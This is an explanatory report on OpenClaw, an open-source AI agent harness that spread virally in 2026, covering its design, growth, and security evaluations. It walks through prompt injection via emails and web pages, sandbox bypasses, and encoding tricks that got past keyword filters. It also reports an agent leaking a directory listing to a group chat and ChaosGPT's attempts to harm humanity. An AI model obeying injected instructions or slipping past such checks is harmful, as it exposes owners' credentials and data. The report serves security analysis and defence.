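# Viral spread of experimental AI agent systems released without safeguards

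## What an experimental agent release is and what it skips

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a language model act on a person's computer and online accounts. It can read mail, edit files, run commands and send messages, and its owner gives it orders through an ordinary chat app. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. It spread worldwide in late January 2026, in the same week that he renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. That week the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht also launched Moltbook, a social network where such agents write the posts. OpenClaw and Moltbook both reached a mass audience before anyone independent had reviewed them.

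### From a chat message to an action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. The model by itself takes in text and returns text. The rest is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. OpenClaw is a harness and contains no model of its own, so each owner connects it to a model provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI whose model the agent then calls over the internet. (Some owners run a model on their own hardware instead.)

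An owner might message the assistant on WhatsApp, asking it to tidy the inbox, archive the newsletters and flag anything that needs a reply. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) traces the parts that such a message passes through. It first reaches the gateway, the OpenClaw process on the owner's machine that links chat apps, the model and the tools. The gateway checks whether the sender may give orders and passes the message on. The harness then assembles the text for the model from the request, the recent conversation, some standing instructions and material from memory. *Agents Unleashed*, DeepLearning.AI's early 2026 account of the episode, describes this memory as a handful of text files about the owner, the agent and the rules the agent should follow. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files.

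The model first responds with a request to use a tool, which is an operation the harness makes available. In this case, the tool lists unread mail. The harness performs the operation with the owner's mail login, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model may next request that one message be archived, and then that another be flagged. It makes perhaps a hundred small choices this way, based on the one sentence the owner typed, before it writes a closing summary, which the gateway delivers to WhatsApp.

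If the assistant can't handle a particular mail service, the owner can install a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A skill is an add-on that consists of a folder of written instructions and often scripts. The model receives the instructions as guidance, so a skill can change what the agent does even when it contains no code.

A timer called a heartbeat can also wake an agent at intervals to act without a new request from its owner. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation lists a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. One of its sample tasks is to check the inbox for urgent unread mail and flag anything time-sensitive. The timer runs through the night unless the owner sets active hours.

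Suppose the sender of one of the newsletters includes a line telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads an email, web page or post as data but obeys text in it as an instruction. The sender doesn't need permission to message the agent, because the owner has told it to read the mail. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to untrusted outside content entering the model's working text without being properly separated from legitimate instructions. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged in Moltbot's *Security*, the project's documentation page as it stood on 30 January 2026, that prompt injection "is not solved", even with strong standing instructions to the model.

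A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. It reduces the harm a fooled agent can do, though the model remains just as easy to fool. How much it helps depends on the task. An agent that tidies mail can easily be cut off from its owner's documents, but it still needs access to the mailbox, and a fooled agent can do considerable harm with that access.

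### Why an agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's

When a chatbot gives bad advice about an inbox, a person reads it and decides whether to follow it. An agent holds the credentials (the passwords and access tokens for the accounts) and acts before the owner reads about it. Some mistakes, such as archiving the wrong message, are easy to undo, but sending an email or leaking a password is not.

An agent can expose private information without an attacker being involved. According to the Moltbot page, on the first day a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in the home directory and share the output, and it posted the entire directory structure to a group chat. The agent had not malfunctioned in the usual sense. The developers summarized most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

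Mistakes also affect an agent's later actions. Wang and colleagues point out that once an agent adopts an altered goal, that goal shapes its later planning and tool use, and can outlast the message that planted it if it gets into long-term memory. One remedy is to have the harness ask the owner before each risky action, which restores human review. But this removes much of the convenience that people install an agent for, and by May 2026 the OpenClaw documentation described running commands without such prompts as the intended default for a single trusted owner.

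### What a large laboratory does before a launch

Large AI companies run many tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a typical example. Much of it concerns abilities that could cause large-scale damage. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development that it could attribute to AI. On hacking, Opus 5.5 matched or beat two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, on every test in the card.

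Next, testers run misuse tests, in which they ask for something harmful and record the response. Anthropic published mixed results for Opus 5.5. In long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent, both in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and in settings where the model operates a computer. In these agent tests, it helped with benign and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. These runs did not include the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection as well as or better than Opus 5 throughout.

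Outsiders do part of the testing. External testing supported Anthropic's finding on AI research. A card that Anthropic published in June 2026 includes two kinds of testing for prompt injection in agents: red teaming by outsiders, who attack the system to find its weak points, and a live bug bounty, which rewards anyone who finds a successful attack.

Finally, someone decides whether to release the model and on what terms. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on two other models and a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. OpenAI's cards have a similar outline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through one from November, which has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement threats, on safeguards and on jailbreaks.

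This process is limited because the company's own staff do most of the testing. If a safety review means that people other than its authors test a system for misuse, malfunction and security flaws before wide use, only the external portion of a system card strictly qualifies. The last step also rests on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides more or less by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

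### Why none of this starts when an outsider builds the agent

A laboratory takes all these steps when it has a new model or a new product of its own. A developer who writes a harness needs only an account with a provider and a place to publish code. Since the developer doesn't train a new model, nobody runs capability tests, writes a model card or formally decides to release the harness.

The model inside the agent may well have been thoroughly reviewed. In January 2026 the Moltbot page recommended Claude Opus 4.5 for being quite good at recognising prompt injections, and Anthropic had tested that model's safeguards, honesty and behaviour as an agent before deploying it. The owner with the untidy inbox could be using this model, but nobody had reviewed it in combination with that owner's mail login, a command line, editable memory files, a timer and a few skills written by strangers.

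More rigorous testing of the model would still have missed risks that come from the software around it. The harness and its settings determine whether a stranger can reach the agent and where the mail password is stored on disk, and a skill's author determines what its script does. Two owners with the same version of OpenClaw can therefore run systems with very different risks. They may also use different models. The documentation warns that smaller and cheaper models are generally more susceptible to instruction hijacking, and if an owner switches to one of them to save money, the tests of Opus 4.5 no longer apply.

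Laboratories make this distinction themselves when they build agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, separates model-level measures, such as training against harmful tasks and prompt injections, from product-level ones, such as sandboxing the agent and restricting its network access. An outside developer who uses the model gets the benefit of its training but has to build a new sandbox. Chat products have product-level measures too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own site, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation, than through the bare API, the programming interface that outside harnesses call.

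Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If a difference in safeguards is enough for Anthropic to give one model two release names, then adding a mailbox and a command line surely makes a third system that should be evaluated separately.

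It is less certain whether that look would have caught the problems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that two company-built agents had weaknesses similar to those of open-source agents, despite stricter development and review. A company's internal process evidently doesn't guarantee that such weaknesses are caught. But testers from outside the development teams did find them, which is an argument for independent review.

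### The gap, and three kinds of release

The gap between release and review is the period when the public uses a system that no independent party has reviewed. OpenClaw's gap began in November 2025 but mattered little for two months because the project had attracted little attention. The danger grew when the number of owners rose sharply, since each had logins to hand over. The length of the gap is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows how many people are using the system and what access they have granted it. A single review will not close the gap permanently, because updates change the harness and owners keep adding skills.

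The effects of the gap depend on who runs the system. With open-source code such as OpenClaw, each owner runs a separate copy. Anyone can look for flaws in the code, but the author cannot switch off the copies or force their owners to install a fix. On a hosted platform run by a start-up or a lone entrepreneur, as Moltbook was at its launch, the operator can fix or close the service for everyone at once. However, outsiders cannot inspect its internal workings as they can with open-source code, and one mistake can expose all the users.

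A "research preview" is an early version that a laboratory releases with a warning that it is unfinished. The laboratory has normally tested the underlying model, runs the service, and can withdraw access. Some recent releases also restrict who gets access, a simple form of staged release. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google pointed to pre-release testing with the US government and offered the model to cyber defenders first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI confined GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. An independent developer could in principle restrict access to a hosted agent in the same way, but anyone can download code from a public repository.

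"Without safeguards" is a matter of degree in all three cases. OpenClaw's developers called it "both a product and an experiment". In its viral week, it ignored unknown senders until the owner approved them, accepted connections only from the owner's own machine by default, and included a command that checks for risky settings. Its documentation told owners to start with the smallest access that still works. But the sandbox was off unless the owner turned it on, and most of the advice assumed that readers knew what a port or a reverse proxy is. *Agents Unleashed* attributes the early trouble to a combination of an open-ended system, insecure design and inexperienced users. This seems right, because controls that owners have to find and configure protect experienced owners best. Many owners took the cruder precaution of giving the agent its own computer.

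## How a prototype reaches a mass audience in days

Peter Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw for his own use, according to a write-up of his talk in the newsletter The AI Corner. One evening in November 2025, he wanted to check from his kitchen on the coding agents running on his computer. He described the idea to a model, the model wrote the code, and an hour later he could exchange WhatsApp messages with his Mac. This is close to vibe coding, which means building software by instructing an AI and reading little or none of the code it writes. He published the tool on 24 November as Warelay.

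The program was renamed CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. It became Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic's lawyers objected to the pun on Claude, and was renamed OpenClaw three days later.

Hardly anyone cared about the program in its first weeks. Steinberger failed to explain it on Twitter, so he began showing it to people in group chats. In early January he let strangers on a Discord server spend a night trying to break his own agent, with one setting that forbade dangerous actions unless he had asked for them. At seven in the morning he shut the program down and went to bed, but he had built it to restart itself, and it kept answering strangers during the ten hours he slept. He woke to about 800 messages, read them all and found that nothing had gone wrong.

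Steinberger calls that night the moment the project went viral. *Agents Unleashed* dates the take-off later, after a post on the forum Hacker News in late January. The two accounts probably describe different audiences, first a circle of enthusiasts and then programmers more broadly.

On 30 January, Steinberger announced the final name in a post on OpenClaw's website and reported over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and 2 million visitors in a single week. Padmanabhan (2026), in *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*, repeated both figures the same day. Anyone could check the star count, which GitHub displays publicly, but the visitor count came only from Steinberger. He also wrote that the project had grown "far beyond what I could maintain alone". He had spent the last few days recruiting maintainers, the people who check and accept changes to the code,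 so the project was only starting to build an internal review team during its busiest week.

By 15 February, 600 contributors had made 10,000 commits, or recorded changes to the code (Willison, 2026). Later that month the project overtook the Linux kernel on GitHub, with 224,000 stars to 218,000, according to Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project*. About a week later it passed React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* reports that this made it the most-starred software on the site, excluding repositories that merely collect links. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) describes it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

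The growth has since almost stopped. Trendshift (2026), a site that tracks GitHub projects, recorded 4,855 new stars in the 61 days to 15 November, or about 80 a day. The average in February was well over 4,000 a day.

| Date in 2026 | GitHub stars | Who states the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | over 100,000 | OpenClaw (Steinberger's post) |
| 15 February | 196,000 | Willison |
| 2 March | 247,000 | the project's page on GitHub |
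| 17 April | 359,000 | OpenClaw (its GitHub overview) |
| 26 August | about 388,000 | GitHub |
| 15 November | 394,500 | Trendshift |

### What a star measures

A GitHub star is a bookmark that any logged-in user can add with one click, without downloading anything, and it normally stays in the count even if that person never returns. People can also install the program without starring it or having a GitHub account. The star count therefore shows how many accounts noticed the project at some point, but is a very poor measure of how many agents are running.

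OpenClaw's GitHub star count may be inflated. *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois*, a French report, collects doubts that developers raised on Hacker News. People can buy stars or have swarms of agents generate them, and some users claimed that OpenClaw starred its own repository during installation. The report describes this last claim as disputed and offers no proof that anyone bought stars for the project. There is better evidence of automation in the project's pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The maintainers told GitHub that some contributors had hundreds open at once, produced by what one maintainer called "automated software factories". Others copied existing pull requests to earn badges that made them look trustworthy. If people automated that much, automated stars are plausible, but nobody has shown how many there are.

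Downloads track use more closely than stars do. By Steinberger's account, weekly downloads fell to a low of around 835,000 in May 2026. People declared the project dead in June, and weekly downloads then climbed to 4.7 million, the highest figure up to the time of his talk. The AI Corner reports this as 4.7 million people, which is too high because download counters generally register each copy fetched. One owner who updates three machines counts three times, and automated build systems count as well. The project gained only about 29,000 stars between mid-April and late August, so public curiosity had largely faded by the time downloads reached their record after June.

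Steinberger also said that more than 18,000 different people had reported a problem or proposed a change within eight months. That takes more effort than giving a star, so it is better evidence of real involvement, though some of those accounts presumably belong to the same software factories. Scans for exposed instances, which are running copies whose control interface can be reached from the public internet, give another partial count because they miss every copy its owner has properly secured. None of these numbers is a count of active owners. The safest reading is that a very large number of people looked at OpenClaw and a smaller, though still large, number ran it.

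### What was in place before the surge

The free code, the chat interface and paid access to a capable model were all available before the last week of January, so they could have contributed to the project's initial spread. Commercial hosting and Chinese corporate adoption came later and can only explain why the project kept growing.

OpenClaw is free, its licence lets anyone copy, change and sell it, and nobody has to approve a download. Installing it was harder. A company selling hosted copies estimates in a press release, ACCESS Newswire's *OpenClaw* (2026), that manual setup takes 30 to 60 minutes of terminal work. The company had an obvious reason to make manual setup sound tedious, but Steinberger agrees that installation was harder than it had to be. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview published by Dawn as *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*, that he had kept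 it that way on purpose so that people would stop and learn what prompt injection is and that AI makes mistakes.

The obstacle didn't put off a mass audience, and for some owners it was part of the appeal. Mowshowitz, in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, quotes a user mocking people who bought a $600 Mac mini to have an assistant answer their two emails a week. Another user joked about spending four hours a day on the setup and $100 a day on the model to get from two emails to none. Jokes on social media prove little about the typical owner, but these fit Steinberger's recollection that the Mac mini, which he had been recommending, sold out.

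The chat interface probably did more to spread the program. By the end of January an owner could reach it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack or Teams, with no new application to learn. When an owner adds an agent to a group chat, everyone in the group sees a demonstration. The best evidence that this matters is Steinberger's own experience that demonstrations worked where written explanations failed. He told non-technical friends that the program was not yet for them, and they got angry with him, which he took as proof that people wanted it. This is a founder's account of his own success, told months later, but it is a believable explanation of why the program reached people who would never browse GitHub.

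Renting the model spared Steinberger what would otherwise have been his largest expense. He did not have to train anything, and each owner paid for the model their own agent used. Fortune (2026) reports that he was still losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. A lone developer can bear that for a while, but could not have paid the model costs of several hundred thousand users.

The closest thing to a test of how much the model mattered came when some owners lost access to theirs. Steinberger had tuned OpenClaw closely to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic then gave him about 24 hours' notice that owners could no longer run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, and he says that depending on one model hurt the project most. Weekly downloads reached their low of 835,000 in May. Rivals were also marketing hard and the novelty was wearing off, so the decline can't be attributed to the lost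 access alone. The later record also suggests that the project could do without cheap access to any one model, as long as owners could find another that was good enough.

Steinberger gave AFP another explanation, that OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies" because they would have worried too much about what could go wrong. This flatters him, but it is consistent with how laboratories release products. A company that tests for misuse and argues over launch terms would be very unlikely to publish an agent with access to a user's mailbox an hour after someone thought of it, or to change it daily in public. Skipping review saved time, which was part of the project's advantage.

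### What the surge attracted

After OpenClaw became famous, well-known people drew more attention to it. *OpenClaw dépasse React* reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, described the activity around it as the most incredible thing close to a science-fiction take-off that he had seen recently. Much of that activity was on Moltbook, where agents appeared to be talking among themselves and people shared screenshots. (Steinberger thinks humans were behind many of those stories.) Moltbook had opened only that week, and OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars by 30 January, so the screenshots and the reactions to them can hardly have started the rise, though they may well have extended it. Interest in the two projects grew at the same time, so it is very hard to tell how much each contributed to the other's growth. Later, when OpenClaw was already widely known, Jensen Huang, the head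 of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "the next ChatGPT".

The attention also drew speculators. According to catalaize's newsletter *OpenClaw*, when Steinberger gave up the Clawdbot name, scammers seized the abandoned accounts within seconds and used them to launch a cryptocurrency token called CLAWD, whose market value peaked at $16 million. *OpenClaw dépasse React* describes an $8 million scam. The figures may measure different things, since a token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens and can be far more than buyers paid. Padmanabhan mentions only that crypto scammers briefly targeted the project's GitHub page.

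Token holders have a reason to keep promoting the token's name, so speculation could in principle have drawn more people to the software. However, no figures connect the token to installations, and the scammers picked the name because it was already famous. The token was mostly a nuisance to the project, and its buyers took on a risk unrelated to running an agent.

Hosting companies made OpenClaw accessible to less technical users. The press release about manual installation, dated 2 February, three days after the last rename, advertised a running agent in under 60 seconds, with no terminal or server to manage. Within a fortnight, a Super Bowl advertisement for ai.com had also publicized OpenClaw indirectly. Kris Marszalek, who had paid $70 million for the ai.com address, was promoting what he called the first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors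 could only reserve a name there, and thought it looked like vaporware, a product that exists only as an announcement.

Neither company gave customer numbers in its promotion, so the size of this effect is unknown, though its direction is clear enough. Steinberger told AFP that he worried about "a whole cottage industry of companies" making installation simpler. He had left the setup difficult as a kind of warning, but under an open licence he couldn't stop others from simplifying it. A host may secure its copies better than a beginner would, but its customers skip the half hour of setup in which they might have learned what they were handing over.

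China followed a similar course on a larger scale. Tencent and the AI company Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and developers adapted the program to DeepSeek's models and to domestic messaging apps. By March, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres had announced measures to build an industry around it, while national authorities were restricting its use in state bodies. Chinese users took it up particularly quickly, according to Dawn, and enthusiasts gathered at events where experts helped them install their agents. The project gained 112,000 stars between 2 March and 17 April. The timing is consistent with a wave of Chinese interest, but the totals don't show where the accounts are. Chinese adoption also shows how a free program can reach a new country without its author doing anything, since local companies supplied the model, the chat app and the marketing.

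### Why the agents of 2023 did so little

Earlier home-made agents had also become famous within weeks. On 30 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. It prompted the model to break a goal into steps, carried out each one and fed the result back. BabyAGI, a short script by the investor Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time and worked similarly, using a running list of tasks. In April an anonymous user set up a copy of Auto-GPT under the name ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. It did little beyond searching the web for powerful weapons, trying to recruit another AI agent and posting threats on Twitter.

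Auto-GPT also had a large audience. According to an October 2026 post on X, reproduced by Trendshift, it had 187,000 stars, nearly as many as OpenClaw had in mid-February. Its popularity did not lead to widespread harm in 2023, which suggests that popularity alone does not make an unreviewed agent dangerous.

The models were much weaker then. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, the model that OpenClaw's documentation recommended the week it went viral, at 320 minutes. In March METR corrected a modelling choice, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Even with the full reduction, the estimate for Opus 4.5 is above 250 minutes, about seventy times that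 for GPT-4.

METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear right answer, so the ratio can't be applied directly to tidying an inbox. It does explain why agents in 2023 got stuck in loops or lost track of the goal after a few steps. An agent that can't finish errands for its owner is no more able to finish them for an attacker. OpenClaw was capable enough to be useful to both its owners and anyone who hijacked a copy.

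The agents also had different levels of access. A typical Auto-GPT user started it from a terminal with a single goal, and by default it asked for approval before each command. OpenClaw's owners gave it access to their mail and messages and left it running day and night. Better models made that seem worthwhile, so the effects of better models and greater access are hard to separate. Still, a stronger model used the way Auto-GPT was would have had less to lose or leak.

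Other projects have spread quickly since. The post that gives Auto-GPT's count also lists Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, at 254,000 stars. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, published his personal setup for Claude Code under the name gstack, and it received 29,000 stars in six days, according to United Nations University. It consists of fifteen roles written as text commands, including an engineering manager and a security officer. This is a milder case than OpenClaw because gstack adds instructions to a product that Anthropic builds and maintains. ZeroClaw is more like OpenClaw. It is an independent personal assistant that its developers advertise as small, fast and "fully autonomous", and it had 33,400 stars by mid-November.

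## What the agent is allowed to do and how it can be confined

In a standard installation, an OpenClaw agent can do almost anything on its computer that the account running it can do, without asking first. To misuse that access, an outsider has to get text to the model, which can happen at several points between a message arriving and the agent acting on it.

### Where outside text gets in

The gateway first checks who sent a chat message. According to Clawdbot's security page of 25 January 2026, a stranger who found the agent's phone number received only a pairing code and couldn't give orders until the owner approved the code. But approval does not limit what someone may ask for. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner has given it. For example, a flatmate whom the owner approved for the shopping list can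 also ask what is in the documents folder.

The harness then assembles the conversation history, memory and skills. At launch it put all direct messages into one main conversation so that the assistant would keep its context across chat apps. This is convenient for a single user, but United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* warns that in a shared installation one user's history, files and API keys (the passwords that programs use) become visible to another. Memory is also vulnerable, because when the agent saves a "fact" from a web page, the page author's words are stored with the owner's own notes. The developers advise owners to treat skill folders as trusted code, because an edited skill can take effect on the agent's next turn.

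Then the model picks an action. An outsider cannot change the model, but anyone whose words reach the assembled text can influence its choice. The newsletter sender in the inbox example can do this without passing the pairing check. Unlike ordinary apps, OpenClaw itself chooses when to use its skills and how to combine them (Fortune, 2026). An owner who separately grants access to a calendar and to restaurant booking pages also allows the agent to use them together, and private appointments could end up in a booking form.

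Finally, the action runs with the rights of the account that runs the gateway, which normally include access to the agent's own secrets. According to the January page, a single folder in the owner's home directory held API keys, WhatsApp credentials and full transcripts. If the owner lets the agent control a browser that is already logged in, it can use those accounts too. The result of each action is added to the text the model reads, so a hostile file or web page can again influence the next step. In some versions, a manipulated model could make lasting, unsafe changes to the gateway's settings, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database.

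### The lethal trifecta

An agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world can leak the data to whoever wrote the content. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, and *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, from the security company Sophos, applied the term to OpenClaw. An agent with access to a mailbox has all three elements, because the old messages are private, strangers write the new ones, and the agent can send mail. Removing any one element prevents this kind of theft, but an agent that cannot send data out can still be tricked into deleting files if it has permission to delete them.

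Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. Sites can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database doesn't treat the text as a command. Language models have no reliable equivalent. A model receives the owner's request, a skill's instructions and the newsletter as one sequence of text, and it has learned from examples which parts to follow. More training can make it follow the wrong part less often, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and blocking one wording doesn't block others. The attacker can also send a thousand newsletters, and the attack succeeds if the model follows just one of them.

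OpenClaw's developers therefore tell owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last, on the assumption that someone will manipulate it. They also close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login check or a sandbox; otherwise, every agent would have a permanently open vulnerability.

The rule fits badly with the default settings, though, because they leave the sandbox and the approval prompts off. If the owner turns on neither, an attacker can do serious damage without bypassing anything, and the developers would not count this as a vulnerability.

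### Defaults at launch and after version 2.0

From the start, the agent had fairly strict controls on who could reach it, but the controls on what it could do were mostly optional. This was still true after version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026.

| Protection | Late January 2026 | After version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of unknown senders | on | on for most chat apps |
| Gateway closed to other machines | on | on, except in container images |
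| Login for the gateway | created by the setup wizard | required before it accepts network connections |
| Sandbox for commands | available, off | available, off |

Published accounts disagree about the second row. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* reports that the gateway listened on every network interface by default. The January version of OpenClaw's security page and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* give the opposite default. Container images may explain part of the discrepancy, since the November version of the security page lists them as a deliberate exception. VentureBeat also warns that, even when owners start from the safe setting, a reverse proxy (a program that relays web traffic) on the same server can make outside requests look local, and the gateway lets local connections in without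 a password.

An owner who skipped the setup wizard at launch could end up with a gateway whose settings any program on the same machine could change.

According to an early, undated copy of OpenClaw's documentation for running commands, the default place to run a command was the "sandbox", but sandboxing was normally off, and commands then ran directly on the owner's machine without approval. After version 2.0, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a command explicitly sent to a sandbox that doesn't exist fails instead.

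The developers also changed what happens when an approval prompt can't reach anyone. In the May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default was to run the command. By July, the document listed refusal as the default. The change helps only owners who have turned the prompts on.

Version 2.0 added protection for passwords and plugins. According to TechSpot, it uses masked credential requests to keep secrets out of the chat history and the model's text, can link to the password manager 1Password, and shows owners where a plugin comes from before they install it. It also added file access restricted to the agent's workspace, and one-time approvals that expire if an automation changes its behaviour. The installer now stops a network installation that would leave OpenClaw open without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

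The same release let several people work in one agent session, so more people's words reach the model. The developers say the sharing controls are not a security boundary. Version 2.0 made it harder to reach the gateway by accident or to find a password in a transcript. It did much less to stop a fooled agent from running commands on the owner's computer, because that protection still depends on a sandbox that most beginners will never turn on.

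### Attack rates in six versions

In April 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies had built on it (*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*). They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories, based largely on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each case asked an agent to do something that would help an attacker, and the researchers recorded how often it complied. They collected a little over 1,200 interactions, which suggests about one attempt at each case per product.

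| Product | Reconnaissance | Discovery | Credential access | Lateral movement | Data exfiltration | All 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 71% | 55% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| KimiClaw | 100% | 69% | 14% | 67% | 0% | 41% |
| ArkClaw | 50% | 76% | 21% | 8% | 13% | 30% |
| QClaw | 100% | 83% | 86% | 67% | 80% | 55% |
| AutoClaw | 93% | 76% | 57% | 25% | 13% | 50% |
| MaxClaw | 50% | 48% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

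Reconnaissance and discovery mean finding out what is on a machine and the network around it. Lateral movement means getting from one machine to another, and exfiltration means sending data out. The agents were worst at refusing reconnaissance and discovery, probably because an attacker looking around uses the same commands as an owner diagnosing a fault. Listing a computer's network addresses counts as a successful attack in this test, although it does no damage by itself.

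These cases account for 26 of the 40 attacks that succeeded against OpenClaw. Without the two categories, the attack success rate falls to about 9% for OpenClaw but is still about 46% for Tencent's QClaw, so QClaw had a much more serious problem than being too willing to help with diagnostics.

The table doesn't cleanly rank the harnesses, because the products ran on different models. The OpenClaw column comes from a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, for example, and the paper pairs QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also ran OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model inside KimiClaw. Attacks succeeded in 40 cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, 50 against OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, and 84 against KimiClaw. Changing the harness made more difference here than changing the model, which supports the argument that reviewing a model is not enough to vet an agent built on it. Wang, Gao and colleagues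 attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive handling of commands.

Keyword filters did not help much. KimiClaw's web interface rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, yet the agent complied with every reconnaissance request. In the OpenClaw tests, the researchers got past keyword checks by disguising or encoding instructions, which the model then decoded. They also found that the agent could print a private key in full in its reply, and that links between folders could lead it out of its workspace.

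All 205 cases in the test are attacks, so an agent that refused every request, or was too weak to complete one, would get a perfect score. Each case also begins after a hostile instruction has reached the agent, so the percentages don't measure how often a stranger gets past pairing or how often a sentence in a newsletter fools the model. A difference of one or two cases in a small category could easily be due to chance. The test is still useful for showing what can follow a successful injection, and relying on the model to refuse is plainly not a sufficient defence.

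### Containers and separate machines

When an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, the agent's commands and file operations run inside it, while the gateway stays outside and holds the logins. By default, the sandbox is a Docker container, a closed-off compartment on the computer with its own files and network settings. That container has no network connection, its system files are read-only, and commands in it run without administrator rights. If text in a newsletter leads the agent to run a hostile command there, the command can't read the owner's documents or contact the attacker.

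The restrictions also hinder legitimate work. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that installing software fails without a network, and the standard image lacks Node, a runtime that some skills need. Owners who hit these obstacles will naturally make exceptions. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, shared folders are writable by default, and connecting the container to Docker's control socket effectively gives it control of the whole machine. Commands with "elevated" rights can also run outside the sandbox, and OpenClaw already documented this bypass on 31 January.

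OpenClaw's minimal example for turning on the sandbox also leaves a large gap, because it isolates group chats and side conversations but runs the owner's main chat on the host. Although that chat is the most trustworthy source of orders, the owner also uses it to ask the agent to read mail, which can let the newsletter's author reach the agent there.

An agent in a container with no network can still leak private data if it can send chat messages through the gateway. According to the November security page, agents with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat apps. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, written for Claude Code users, says that any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Isolation doesn't keep files from the model provider either, because the harness still sends the provider the text the model works on.

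A separate computer is easier for a beginner to understand. It protects the files on the main machine, but not a mailbox the agent can log in to. Sophos advises running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. This is probably the safest advice about the program, but it rules out the tasks most people would want a personal assistant to do.

NanoClaw, a much smaller open-source assistant from early 2026, runs its agents in containers by default and lets them see only the folders the owner has shared. VentureBeat describes Moltworker, published by the internet company Cloudflare, which runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine that disappears when the task ends. Malware cannot persist in such a machine, but the owner has to trust Cloudflare's servers. Ahmed, a blogger, tried nono, a tool that uses the operating system's own controls to keep OpenClaw out of the home directory.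 Once nono applies a restriction, neither the agent nor a hostile skill can loosen it.

All three limit which files a fooled agent can reach, but none can distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one. An owner who gives a NanoClaw agent a mailbox and internet access therefore recreates the lethal trifecta inside the container.

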